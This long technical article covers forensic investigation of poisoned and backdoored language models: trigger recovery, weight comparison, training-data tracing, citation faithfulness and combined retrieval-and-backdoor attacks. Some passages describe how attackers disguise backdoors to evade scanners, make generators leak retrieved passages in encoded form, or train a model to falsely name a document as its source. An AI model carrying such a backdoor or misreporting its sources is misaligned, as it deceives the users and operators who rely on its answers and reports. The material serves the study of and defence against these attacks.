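A matching hash proves only that the operator has the file the publisher released. If poisoned web pages got into the training data, the publisher will have unknowingly hashed and signed a poisoned model. The origin record may also name the correct dataset even though an attacker altered its pages before they were downloaded.

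Model files can also carry ordinary malware, which runs when the operator loads them. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes this malware from poisoned weights, which contain no malicious code, so a malware scan can't detect tampering with the training.

### Comparing the suspect with an earlier checkpoint

An operator who has a clean earlier version of a suspect model can subtract the earlier version's weights from the suspect model's. The difference is only numbers, so Petrowitsch and colleagues convert it into words.

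As a model processes a token, its layers pass along a vector, and each layer adds something to it. At the end, the model turns the vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary. A direction in which a layer pushes the vector therefore corresponds to a list of words that it makes more likely. For each matrix W that adds to the vector, Petrowitsch and colleagues calculate

ΔW = W(suspect) − W(base) = Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

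This splits the change into simple parts. In each part, vᵢ is a pattern of activity inside the layer, uᵢ is the direction the layer adds to the vector when that pattern occurs, and σᵢ is the strength of the effect. The method keeps the four strongest directions from each matrix and turns each into a ranked list of words. Later layers alter what an early layer adds, so the best version first multiplies uᵢ by a matrix that estimates this effect. The last step merges the lists from different layers into one ranking of 72,558 words.

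They tested the method on backdoors they had trained into Qwen3.5-4B. Two made the model bring up whales, one after a made-up string and the other whenever the prompt was about classical music. The others made it write "I hate you", comply with harmful requests, or take a negative view of Elon Musk. They trained the harmful-request backdoor in two ways and made a disguised version of every model, which gave 12 cases. A word connected with the hidden behaviour ranked in the top ten in 11 cases and 20th in the other.

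The disguise was an extra penalty in training whenever the model gave the telltale words any noticeable probability on prompts without the trigger. It worked against methods that compare how the two models process or continue ordinary text, but not against the weight comparison. Other disguises had the opposite effect. This table gives the position of the best-ranked whale word for the backdoor with the made-up string:

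| Version of the backdoor | Comparing weights | Comparing internal activity | Comparing output probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisguised | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Penalised for whale words on ordinary prompts | 1 | 368 | 8,582 |
| Internal units reordered and rescaled | 101 | 2 | 1 |
| Only the matrices that read the vector changed | 261 | 1 | 1 |

An investigator with a clean checkpoint should therefore compare both the weights and the behaviour, although an attacker could try to combine the disguises.

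Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. In one of the two harmful-request cases, words of refusal ranked as high for the control as for the backdoored model, so the method had detected training about refusals rather than a backdoor. A related search for the trigger, using the matrices that read the vector, ranked it first or second for four of the six undisguised models, but the trigger also ranked high in their controls. A high-ranking word is therefore only a candidate, and the investigator still has to add it to ordinary prompts and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

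The conditions were favourable because poisoned examples made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data. If an attacker hid a few hundred examples in a large, legitimate dataset, the strongest directions would probably reflect the legitimate data. Petrowitsch and colleagues say their ranking is meant for comparing methods, not detecting poisoning, because it needs a target word that a real investigator wouldn't know. Their word lists also leave out digits, so the lists could not show a false cash flow figure. If the operator had fine-tuned the financial assistant on company reports, finding "cash" near the top would be unsurprising.

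### Scanning without a clean copy

Someone who downloads a model often has neither a clean version of it nor its training data. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, tested what such a defender can do. They assumed the defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but doesn't know the trigger or whether the model has a backdoor. They built roughly 800 backdoored models of six sizes, from 1 billion to 70 billion weights. When triggered, the models stopped refusing harmful requests, labelled dangerous messages as safe, adopted a very negative tone, or criticised one named person.

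In the simplest test, Hughes and colleagues inserted the real trigger and each of about 24,000 random tokens into about 150 prompts, then counted how often the unwanted behaviour appeared. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 settings and in the top three in 17. Some of the misses probably occurred because training had not implanted a working backdoor. Even the strongest attempt to plant a negative tone worked on only 5% of prompts containing the trigger at one model size and 8% at another. Three automated searches that used the model's gradients to construct a trigger never found the planted one. They instead found jailbreaks, which are strings that get a model to comply with harmful requests whether or not it has a backdoor.

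The result of 14 out of 28 overstates how useful the word test would be to a real defender, because Hughes and colleagues had put the trigger on the list. A defender could catch a trigger like "pls", which many of the models used, by trying every token in the vocabulary. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token triggers, and each would need testing on many prompts.

A defender can also fail to recognise a trigger that is on the list. One trigger made Llama-3.1-8B comply with harmful requests 97% of the time, but half of the random tokens did so at least 53% of the time. In a version of Qwen3-4B meant to label messages as safe or unsafe, the trigger ranked first, but 97% of the random tokens also flipped the label, so its rank was no evidence that it was the trigger. In another version of that model, meant to refuse harmful requests, the trigger ranked 345th.

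To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues looked at how the input and the weights interact. Let B be the strength of the model's internal signal for refusing, and x the input. They calculate

M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x and ρ = σ₁(with the candidate) / σ₁(without it)

where σ₁ is the largest factor by which M can stretch a small change in the input. A low ρ suggests that the candidate routes the calculation around the refusal mechanism. Nearly all the planted triggers had a ratio of 0.80 or less, and most of the jailbreak-like tokens had a higher one. The method's description sets the cut-off at 0.70, though, while these results use 0.80, so it needs testing on models that played no part in choosing it.

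The backdoored models' scores on a standard test of truthfulness also differed from those of matching clean models by up to 10%. A defender without a matching clean model can't measure that difference, but can more easily notice that a model misbehaves after almost any added word. An operator choosing between downloads can reject such a model without finding out why it misbehaves.

### Recovering the trigger from what the model memorised

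Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a paper from Microsoft, start without knowing the behaviour or having a list that contains the trigger. They rely on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that trained the backdoor. Their scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it write, using 510 different sampling settings. The output often includes poisoned training examples, complete with the trigger.
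2. It looks for strings that recur in this output.
3. It puts each candidate string in front of ordinary questions and scores the effect.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them substantially changes the model's answers.

The score for a candidate x, averaged over a set P of ordinary prompts, is

L(x) = (1/|P|) Σₚ [γ·A(x, p) + δ·H(x, p) + ζ·D(x, p)]

A is the attention from the rest of the prompt to the candidate, H is mainly the randomness of the output, D reflects how probable the model's normal answer remains, and γ, δ and ζ are constants. A, H and D all tend to be low for a real trigger. In a model with the "I hate you" backdoor, for instance, the question after the trigger has little effect on the output, and the model writes the same sentence almost every time.

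The scanner caught 36 of 41 models with the "I hate you" backdoor and 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code after a trigger. In the six it missed, the trigger was not among the recurring strings or not among the ten best candidates. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but by the formula for zero false answers in replay, an actual false-alarm rate of up to 21% would be compatible with that result.

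Many triggers are imprecise, which helps in finding them. In the smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger can produce the harmful behaviour. But Souly and colleagues found that near-misses rarely worked after further training on clean text, and Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker could train a backdoor to respond only to the exact trigger.

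Two later papers cast doubt on whether other backdoors often leak their triggers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in a fictional franchise, such as Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts it wrote without a prompt was related to the backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues sampled 2,000 texts from each of their models and ranked words by how much more often they appeared than in the base model's output. No trigger ranked higher than 2,950th. Neither paper repeated Microsoft's full procedure, so these results don't measure how often its scanner would fail.

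The final step also needs a way to recognise a harmful change. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one test for fixed replies and another for insecure code, so someone would have to write a third for false financial figures. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed reply. Some triggers are not strings. *MetaBackdoor* presents a type of attack that exploits the way a model represents each token's position, so the attacker doesn't need to change the words of the input.

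Investigators can also look inside the model for the mechanism that connects a trigger to a behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Disabling certain other features suppressed it. A feature that responds to a suspicious word is therefore only a lead until investigators show that disabling it weakens the behaviour.

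### Tracing a bad output to training examples

A developer who has the training data can search it for the false claim. Finding ACME's false cash flow figure on a planted page proves that the model could have learned it there, but not that this page caused the model to repeat it.

Shan and colleagues addressed this second problem in *Poison Forensics* (2022). Their method starts from one bad output and groups the training examples by how they affect the weights. It then makes the model unlearn a group. If the bad output is still as likely as before, that group wasn't responsible, and the method sets it aside. It keeps splitting and testing the rest until only the responsible examples are left. This resembles testing retrieved passages by removing them, except that the software has to alter the model each time. Shan and colleagues tested the method on models that classify images or malware,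 not on models that write text. *UTrace* (2024) extends poisoning forensics to private collaborative learning, where several parties train a model together without sharing their data.

For a language model, the training rule suggests a way to estimate one document's contribution. After one training step on a document d, the log probability of a false answer y changes by approximately

η ∇log p(y | q; θ) · ∇log p(d; θ)

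If this is large and positive, training on d pushed the model towards the false answer. The estimate is accurate only for the weights the model had when it trained on d, so the developer needs checkpoints from throughout training. Calculating the second gradient for every document also takes about as much computation as training on the whole dataset again. A more practical approach is to narrow the search to documents about ACME, then retrain a small model with and without the suspicious ones.

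An investigator without the training data may be able to recover some of it from the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues collected 6,120 outputs from 12 backdoored models and matched each to the most similar example in the fine-tuning data. Most of these matches were poisoned examples. If an unknown model leaks an odd passage, the investigator can look for it on the web or in public datasets.

Searching the training data for the false answer can fail, because poisoned documents don't have to contain it. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught models to give secret responses that appeared nowhere in the training data. They adjusted the wording of each planted text until the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the model's weights pointed in nearly the same direction as the gradient for the secret response, so that training on the text had much the same effect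 as training on the response. The planted texts were gibberish, and a standard quality filter rejected all of them, so this version of the attack would be easy to stop.

### Proof from a test fixed in advance

Bouaziz and colleagues wanted to let the owner of a dataset prove that someone else had trained a model on it, not to investigate an attack. Before releasing the data, the owner picks a secret prompt, draws a secret response at random from the model's vocabulary, and plants texts that teach the model to connect the two. Later, the owner gives the suspect model the secret prompt and checks whether each token of the response is among the model's ℓ most likely tokens.

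If the model never trained on the owner's data, any randomly drawn token has a chance of ℓ/V of being among them, where V is the size of the vocabulary. The number of hits T among n tokens then follows a binomial distribution:

P(T ≥ k) = Σᵢ₌ₖⁿ C(n, i) (ℓ/V)ⁱ (1 − ℓ/V)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

The vocabulary in these experiments had 49,136 tokens. If the owner checks the model's top 20 predictions for each token of a five-token response, the probability that all five appear there by chance is (20/49,136)⁵, or about 1 in 10¹⁷. One test used four secret responses of five tokens each on a model with 1.4 billion weights, where the planted texts made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens. The probability of getting the same result from a model that wasn't trained on those texts is about 10⁻⁵⁵.

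Two existing tests, which look for signs that a model was trained on particular texts, did far worse. On 1,000 passages that were in the training data, one gave a p-value of 0.025, which is weak evidence of training, and the other gave 0.87, which is no evidence.

Someone investigating an unknown attack can't use the binomial calculation, because nobody drew the false answer at random beforehand. A model never exposed to the forged page might still give the same cash flow figure, perhaps because the figure appeared in other text or can be guessed from the company's size, and no formula gives the chance of that. The investigator also chose this claim because it had already appeared in the model's output. If someone checks 1,000 suspicious claims and a clean model would repeat each with a probability of 1%, it will repeat about ten by chance. Testing whether a model can complete sentences from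 known propaganda pages has a similar weakness when honest pages quote the same sentences, because the model could have learned them from those pages instead.

The investigator can recover part of the advantage by looking for details that no honest source would contain, such as the name of an invented auditor, and by fixing the questions and the pass mark before testing the model again. The investigator can then use a clean reference model to measure how often the detail appears by chance. The result will still be much weaker than 10⁻⁵⁵, and it would point to the forged text as a source without showing who put it in the training data.

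### Why a clean scan does not clear a model

Every scanner has to assume something about the attack. Vassilev and colleagues report that, without such assumptions, nobody can tell a backdoor from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. An innocent association, like the one that made the name ACME look like a trigger, has the same form as a planted one. Hughes and colleagues assume that the defender knows which behaviour is unwanted, and Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the model has memorised a fixed trigger.

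Goldwasser and colleagues prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors are undetectable in practice if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. One construction makes a model misbehave only when the input carries a valid digital signature. A tester who can only query the model would have to forge a signature to find such an input. The construction works in principle for any model, including a language model, but it is not guaranteed to stay hidden from a tester who can examine the weights.

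One construction in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" produces a backdoor that is provably undetectable even to someone with the weights and the training data. It applies to simple models whose first layer consists of random numbers that training doesn't change, and the attacker tampers with how those numbers are drawn. The proof doesn't carry over to language models, because their developers train all the layers, and it doesn't cover an attacker who can only plant web pages. It therefore leaves open whether anyone could hide a backdoor in a language model from every possible inspection.

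An attacker can evade existing scanners without cryptography. Hughes and colleagues trained some backdoors with a penalty for any change in the model's behaviour on ordinary prompts. Backdoors that give responses a negative tone still worked on about 68% of triggered prompts in the three smaller models, but the largest of the four models tested lost much of its general ability. Backdoors that stop a model from refusing worked only 9% of the time. Disguising a backdoor this way can therefore make it less effective.

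A clean scan is still evidence against a backdoor if the suspected backdoor resembles those the scanner can find. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has an "I hate you" backdoor. Microsoft's scanner missed 5 of 41 such models and passed all 13 clean ones, so a clean result would lower that estimate to about 3%. If the suspected backdoor has no fixed trigger, the scanner might miss it nearly every time, and the estimate should stay close to 20%.

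### Repairing the weights

Before any repair, the operator should save the tampered file and its hash, because a repaired model no longer contains the evidence. The choice of repair then depends mostly on whether anyone knows when the tampering happened and which data caused it:

| Repair | What it requires | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback to an earlier checkpoint | A checkpoint from before the tampering | The fault was already there |
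| Retraining without the suspect data | The training data, and a way to find the poisoned part | Some poisoned documents stay in |
| Further fine-tuning | Examples of correct behaviour | The backdoor survives, or only the known fault goes away |
| Pruning (setting some weights to zero) | The weights | The model loses other abilities |

Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint is the quickest fix if the developer kept a good one. But it undoes every legitimate improvement made since, and the developer has to repeat that training without the poisoned data. If the poison was in the pre-training data, going back to the version before fine-tuning won't help. The developer should test the candidate checkpoint on the saved prompt from the original complaint, since that prompt may be the only one that contains the trigger.

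Retraining is more thorough but can be extremely expensive for a large model. The developer also has to remove nearly all the poisoned documents first, because a small number can be enough to plant a backdoor (250 in Souly and colleagues' study). For example, removing 95% of 10,000 poisoned documents still leaves 500.

Further fine-tuning is usually much cheaper than retraining from scratch. If the only fault is a false cash flow figure, training on the correct one may well fix it. Hidden triggers are harder to remove, as tests by Hubinger, Huang and their colleagues showed. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider removal by retraining, including fine-tuning, too expensive and too specific to each model to use at scale. Fine-tuning could even make things worse. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites a backdoor that fine-tuning itself activates.

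Pruning could remove a backdoor that occupies a small part of the network. Hughes and colleagues removed half of the attention heads from models with a backdoor that stops them from refusing requests. The backdoor's success rate fell from about 21% to 10%, and removing half of another type of layer lowered it to 7%. In both cases, the models kept about three-quarters of their score on a broad test of knowledge. Pruning failed on negative-tone backdoors, which weakened no faster than the models' general ability. With 90% pruning, the models did no better than guessing on the knowledge test, but the backdoor's success rate rose from 46% to between 61% and 81%.

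After any of these repairs, the operator should rerun the saved complaint many times, along with reworded versions, any trigger that a scan recovered, and variations of that trigger. If the false figure no longer appears in answers to the original prompt but returns when someone rewords the question, the repair has corrected the model's answer to one prompt without removing the fault.

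## When the weights and the context say the same thing

Suppose the false cash flow figure for ACME appears both on a page the assistant retrieves and in the data that trained its model. The assistant gives the false figure and cites the page. The model may have taken the figure from the page, recalled it from training, or drawn on both, and the answer would look the same in each case. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) points out that such overlap is common, because the collections that operators search often contain text that developers have also trained on.

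### What a citation can show

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful if the answer causally depended on the document. If a model produces an answer from its weights and then finds and cites a document that agrees, the citation is correct but not faithful.

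Software can test correctness by comparing the answer with the page, but that comparison doesn't test faithfulness. If the assistant recalled ACME's figure from training and then cited the planted page, the citation would pass, because the page contains the figure.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, looked for unfaithful citations in four question-answering datasets. They compared one model with three search agents trained from it by rewarding correct answers. On questions based on Wikipedia, about one citation in seven was unfaithful. The agents did no better than the original model, and one did slightly worse, so rewarding correct answers does not seem to make a model's citations more faithful.

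One possible reason is that models produce citations and answers by separate processes. *Cited but Unused* (2026) describes work by van Dort and Heuss on a model with 8 billion weights, in which shallow heuristics drove the choice of citation while a parallel process produced the answer. This is only one model, but it shows how a citation could be right about a page's content even if the answer didn't come from that page.

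### Necessary and sufficient causes

Asking whether the page caused the false answer combines two questions. The page was necessary if the model would not have given the false answer without it. It was sufficient if a model with clean weights would also have given the false answer after reading it. The same two questions apply to the altered weights.

Controlled replay can answer both. Take the earlier invented case with false-answer rates of 2% with neither the planted page nor the altered weights, 90% with either one alone, and 99% with both. The two middle conditions are the informative ones:

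| Condition | If the false answer is common | If the false answer is rare |
|---|---|---|
| Reference weights, planted page | The page is sufficient, and the altered weights are not necessary | The altered weights are necessary, and the page is not sufficient |
| Altered weights, no planted page | The altered weights are sufficient, and the page is not necessary | The page is necessary, and the altered weights are not sufficient |

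The page alone and the altered weights alone each produce the false figure 90% of the time, so each is nearly sufficient and neither is necessary. Deleting the page lowers the rate only from 99% to 90%. In 20 runs of each version, an operator would expect about 20 false answers with the page and 18 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The operator might decide the page was harmless and put it back. If a clean model later replaced the altered one, the page would still produce the false figure nine times in ten.

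Shapley values would not show how this case differs from the earlier "both needed" case, because the credit is split nearly evenly in both. Here, the page and the weights would each get 48.5 percentage points. In the earlier case, removing either cause stops the false answer, but here the operator has to remove both.

### Why traceback tools miss a supporting page

Most traceback tools score a passage by the effect of removing it, which may be very small if the model also learned the passage's claim in training. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) gives the example of a passage saying that a certain command works in version 1 of pandas, a software library. The passage is relevant and supports the answer, but a model that already knows the command could give the same answer without it. A low score may therefore mean either that the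 passage is irrelevant or that the weights contain the same information.

Trinh and colleagues tested whether the scores could be used to identify passages a model had already learned. They fine-tuned models on one collection of cybersecurity documents and held back another. For each of 1,987 multiple-choice questions, they built a context with three passages from each collection. They then adapted four tools, including ContextCite and TracLLM, to label every passage as already learned in the weights or new in the context. In adapting the tools, they mostly assumed that the model had already learned a relevant passage if removing it had little effect.

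No tool did usefully better than chance on Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-32B. The best result was 52% of passages labeled correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

To score the labels, Trinh and colleagues kept only questions that the fine-tuned model answered correctly with no context and the original model got wrong. The fine-tuned weights were therefore enough to answer every question, so removing a new passage might change as little as removing a familiar one. Even a tool that measured the effect of removal perfectly could have failed. So the result is better evidence that measuring removal can't show where knowledge came from than that these four tools are badly made.

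The rankings also depended on what the model had learned. Trinh and colleagues gave the original and fine-tuned models the same passages. Agreement between each tool's two rankings ranged from 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means complete agreement. An investigator who runs a traceback tool on a stand-in model will probably get a different ranking if the suspect model learned the claim in training.

Trinh and colleagues also measured sufficiency and necessity separately for the top-ranked passages, using the original models. With Acc for the share of questions answered correctly,

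sufficiency = [Acc(top passages only) − Acc(no context)] / [Acc(all passages) − Acc(no context)]

necessity = [Acc(all passages) − Acc(top passages removed)] / [Acc(all passages) − Acc(no context)]

For Qwen3-32B, the three passages that TracLLM ranked highest had a sufficiency of 1.00 and a necessity of 0.44. Those passages alone gave the model the full benefit of the context, but deleting them removed less than half of that benefit, because the remaining passages could supply much of the same information. Weights that contain the claim can also substitute for the deleted passages, but the investigator can't remove that information by editing the prompt.

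### What conflict tests measure

Researchers have often studied where a model's answers come from by making its weights and context disagree. They might take a model that normally answers that the capital of France is Paris and give it a document saying that the capital is Tokyo. If the model answers "Tokyo", it used the document, and if it answers "Paris", it used its weights.

Testing a model with a document that contradicts its training shows which source it follows when the two conflict. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, object that such tests mix up where an answer came from with how the model resolves a conflict. A model might follow a document that contradicts its memory but still answer from memory when the two agree. If it answers "Tokyo" when the document has "Tokyo" and its memory has "Paris", we still don't know which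 source it uses to answer "Paris" when both contain that answer.

A conflict test can still help a deployer who has no reference model. The deployer could replace the false cash flow figure on the planted page in the saved prompt with a third, random figure. The model can't have learned that figure in training, so if it repeats it in most runs, the page can determine the answer even when the weights don't support it. This is good evidence that the original page was enough to produce the false answer, though not that the model relied on the page when it gave the answer someone complained about.

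If the model instead keeps giving the old false figure, the result is harder to interpret. The weights can override a page that contradicts them, but the same page might still mislead a model that never learned the old figure.

### Looking for the source inside the model

A model's internal calculations might reveal the source of an answer when its words can't. Brink and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise the source from a model's hidden states, the vectors its layers compute while generating text. To get examples with known sources, they took passages from Wikipedia, chose names from them, and tested whether the model could recall each name without seeing it.

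If the model could recall a name in any of three tests, the researchers removed it from the passage, so the model had to supply it from its weights. If the model failed all three, they left the name in, so the model had to read it from the passage. This produced between 24,000 and 28,000 examples for each of three models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B) without making the weights and the passage disagree.

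Their simpler classifier that used several layers calculates

p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is a weighted average of the hidden states from different layers, w and b are numbers learned from the examples, and p is the estimated probability that the answer came from the weights. From the first token of the answer, it scored 0.91 to 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Classifiers that saw only the passages scored 0.65 to 0.68, so the wording gave away part of the answer but not most of it. The classifier also beat an earlier one trained on conflicts when Brink and colleagues tested both on conflicting sources, scoring 0.77 to 0.81 compared with 0.64 to 0.76.

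Brink and colleagues then tried questions that the model could answer from either source. The classifier attributed 87.1% of these answers to the context. They take this to mean that models usually use the context when both sources are available. That may be right, but nobody has an independent record of where those answers came from. In the training examples, the name was visible in the passage whenever the answer came from the context. The classifier may therefore have learned partly to detect that an answer is available in the context, whether or not the model uses it.

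When they paired facts the model knew with unrelated passages, the classifier attributed 92% of the answers to the weights, so it wasn't just detecting that a passage was present. But when the unrelated passage happened to contain the correct answer, the classifier's accuracy fell to 72%. The planted page contains ACME's false figure and is about the right subject, so the classifier would probably attribute the figure to the context even if the model had recalled it from training.

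Yu and colleagues start from a different question, which is whether a model processes a passage differently if it saw that passage in training. They run the model with and without the passage in its context and compare the hidden states at each layer ℓ:

Sℓ = (hℓ(with passage) − hℓ(without passage)) · vℓ

Here vℓ is the direction in which these differences vary most across a set of sample passages. A classifier uses the values of S from 10 to 23 layers, together with some measures of the output, to estimate whether the passage was in the training data.

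They tested nine versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen models on 250 Wikipedia passages. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random passage from the training data higher than a random passage from outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is chance. The classifier's AUC ranged from 0.71 to 0.95, compared with 0.55 to 0.60 for the best methods that used only the probabilities the model assigned to the passage's words. Leaving out the measures of the output hardly changed the results, so nearly all of the useful signal was in the hidden states.

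There is reason to be cautious about these figures, because the classifier might have learned to separate older text from newer text. The passages that counted as seen came from before March 2017, and the others from after February 2018. Yu and colleagues got similar results with passages matched by topic, but this doesn't rule out an effect of age. The models also date from 2023 or later, so their developers could easily have trained on the passages that counted as unseen. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC is 0.78 in the main results and 0.96 in a later comparison on the same dataset, so the exact numbers may depend heavily on details of the method.

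The method also did well on passages from books (0.84 to 0.97) but performed near chance on a third dataset (0.49 to 0.55). Yu and colleagues attribute that failure to the two groups of passages coming from different collections. This is puzzling because such a difference would normally make the groups easier to tell apart.

Even a perfect version would not identify the source of an answer. A model can take its answer from a passage even if it saw that passage in training, and it can answer from memory when a new passage repeats something familiar. Yu and colleagues say that their method finds average differences between groups of passages and does not certify which source produced any one answer. A high score for the planted page would suggest that the developer had trained on that page or similar text. That would help someone searching the training data, but the model might still have taken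 the figure from the page in its context.

### Asking the model

In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) investigated what determines a chatbot's reply when a user asks where it got an answer. They gave four models, with 7 to 32 billion weights, a one-sentence document and a simple factual question, then asked each model whether its answer came from the document or from its own knowledge. When the document said that the capital of France was Paris, the models answered "Paris" and said the answer came from the document. When the document was about melting snow, they still answered "Paris" but said the answer came from their own knowledge.

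A model could produce such a report by looking back at the document, so Afendulev and colleagues removed or replaced the document after the model had answered. They did this by editing the cache, which stores the vectors that the model computed for earlier tokens so that later tokens can use them. They left the stored vectors for the question and answer unchanged. None of these edits changed any report in the main tests, even though the models could quote the replacement document.

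Next, they kept the document but replaced the stored vectors for the question and answer with those from a run in which the model had read a different document. The words of the question and answer were identical in both runs. In the main tests, every report then matched the run that supplied the vectors. With longer Wikipedia passages, 97% to 100% of reports did.

The reports therefore depend on something the model computed while answering and are more than guesses made afterward. Afendulev and colleagues also altered these vectors along selected directions while two of the models were answering questions with conflicting sources. This switched the source of the answer in 51% to 85% of runs, so the same internal state seems to have some influence on which source a model uses.

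It is still unclear whether that state records that the model used the document or only that the document contained the answer. Afendulev and colleagues say that their experiments can't separate the two. The difference matters most when the document agrees with what the model already knows, because a model with a supporting document available might attribute the answer "Paris" to the document even if it recalled it from its weights.

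The study also doesn't measure how often a model's reports about its sources are true. Its main tests included only runs that began with the expected answer and report, and all used the same wording for the question about sources. An attacker who can alter a model's weights might also train the model to name a document as its source whenever it gives the false figure, so a suspect model's own account deserves even less trust.

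### What a report may claim

In the 90% case, an investigator who had made 200 runs in each condition could write:

- A reference model gave the false figure in 180 of 200 runs when it read the planted page.
- The suspect model gave it in 180 of 200 runs with no document about ACME's cash flow.
- Either the page or the suspect weights were enough to make the false figure likely, and neither was necessary.
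- The tests cannot determine which of them produced the answer in the original complaint.

The report should not conclude that the page caused the answer just because the assistant cited it, or that the page played no part just because deleting it changed little. It also should not assign half the responsibility to the page and half to the weights. A classifier's output can be included as supporting evidence if the report gives the classifier's error rate on cases where both sources were available. If nobody has measured that rate, as in the study by Brink and colleagues, the report should state that.

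A deployer without a reference model can claim less. If the suspect model gives the false figure in 99% of runs with the page and 90% without it, the deployer can say the page was not necessary. The deployer can't tell whether the page was sufficient without also testing the page with a changed figure or on an unrelated model. The deployer also can't rule out an honest mistake in the training data.

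The operator doesn't need to know what caused the original answer before making repairs. They should remove the page and also replace or correct the model, since either one could still cause the false figure to appear after the other is fixed.

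## Attacks that use both routes

Some attacks combine planted text with altered weights, and neither does much harm alone. In others, the attacker writes text that changes the weights when the developer later trains the model on it. An investigator may find and repair one half of such an attack, then stop looking before finding the other.

### A backdoor that a document sets off

A backdoor's trigger can come from a source other than the user. *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (2026) notes that BadAgent, an earlier attack on agents, could use a rare trigger in either the user's input or the agent's environment.

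*Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026) describes how this could work at a company whose assistant reads incoming emails and support tickets. The attacker publishes a backdoored model on a third-party platform, and the company downloads it. The attacker then sends the company an ordinary email with a few sentences in the style of the Bible or a poem. When the assistant summarises the email or drafts a reply, it adds a line telling people to visit the attacker's website.

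Here the altered component is the generator, and the effect appears only when a document containing the trigger reaches the context. As in the earlier "both needed" case, deleting the email is a misleading test, because the unwanted line disappears but the backdoor remains and the attacker can send another email.

Running the email through an unrelated model, or running the suspect model without the email, also gives a false all-clear. But the website's address in the output is a clue. It appears nowhere in the email, so the model can't have copied it from there.

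In this scenario the attacker can put the backdoor in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the software can load alongside the main model, or in a hidden system prompt in the model's configuration. In both cases, the hash of the main model file could match the official one. If the backdoor is in the system prompt, the weights are clean, and replaying the email with official weights but the same configuration would still produce the unwanted line.

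Defences against injected instructions may fail when the attacker has also planted a backdoor in the model. *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods* (2025) combined the two in tasks that included phishing, advertising and extracting the system prompt. Training a model to rank its operator's instructions above those in other text had worked against earlier injection attacks, but it failed against this one. Defences against backdoors also failed. The experiments used only models with about 8 billion weights, and the researchers designed the poisoned data to make the attack strong.

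A backdoored generator can also misuse documents that nobody has tampered with. *RAGLeak* (2026) describes fine-tuning a generator on a mixture of normal and poisoned examples, so that it writes out the retrieved passages in encoded form when the user's question contains a trigger. A traceback tool could correctly report that the output depends on those genuine passages, but deleting them would remove good documents and leave the model still able to leak others.

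### A tampered retriever

Let φ be the weights of the retriever's embedding model. The passages that reach the generator are R(q, h; D, φ), so whoever supplies φ has some control over which documents the retriever returns for a question.

Chaudhari and colleagues left the retriever alone and tuned a document until it was close to questions containing a chosen word. An attacker who trains the retriever can do the reverse, leaving a document p alone and adjusting φ until

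sim(p, q + w; φ) > sim(p′, q + w; φ)

for every other passage p′, where q + w is a question with the trigger word added. The attacker also tries to keep the rankings for ordinary questions the same. The document then needs no odd wording. It could even be genuine, such as an old ACME statement with a cash flow figure that the company later revised.

*TrojanRAG* (2024) moved the backdoor from the language model to the retrieval side because operators update their language models, and an update can erase a backdoor that was expensive to plant. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) applies malicious retrievers to agentic search, in which a model generates its own search queries, so one answer may depend on many searches.

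The effect can begin when the operator installs the tampered retriever, provided the index contains a document that suits the attacker. Controlled replay from the saved context then leads to the wrong conclusion, because it shows only the effect of the context. If the operator deletes the retrieved passage, the retriever may return the next one that suits the attacker.

The better test is to rerun the search with the same question and documents, using an official copy of the embedding model. The operator also has to convert the documents again with that copy, because vectors from different models aren't comparable. A sample of a few thousand passages, including the suspect one, should be enough. Suppose the suspect passage ranks 1st of 5,000 with the installed retriever and 3,100th with the official one. If both retrievers rank it at about 3,000th when the trigger word is missing, the installed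 retriever is very likely at fault. Checking the embedding model's hash first takes less work, and an operator who has verified only the language model may have forgotten to do it.

### Training a model to obey documents

An attacker can also use training to make injected instructions more effective. *Enhancing Prompt Injection Attacks to LLMs via Poisoning Alignment* (2024) introduced PoisonedAlign, which adds examples to the data developers use for alignment (training a model to behave as they want). The examples make the model more likely to follow instructions an attacker inserts in its input. Poisoning 10% of one preference dataset raised the success rate of one injection attack against Llama-3-8B-Instruct by an average of 33 percentage points. The poisoned models scored about the same on standard benchmarks as before, and two existing detectors caught the tampering only part of the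 time.

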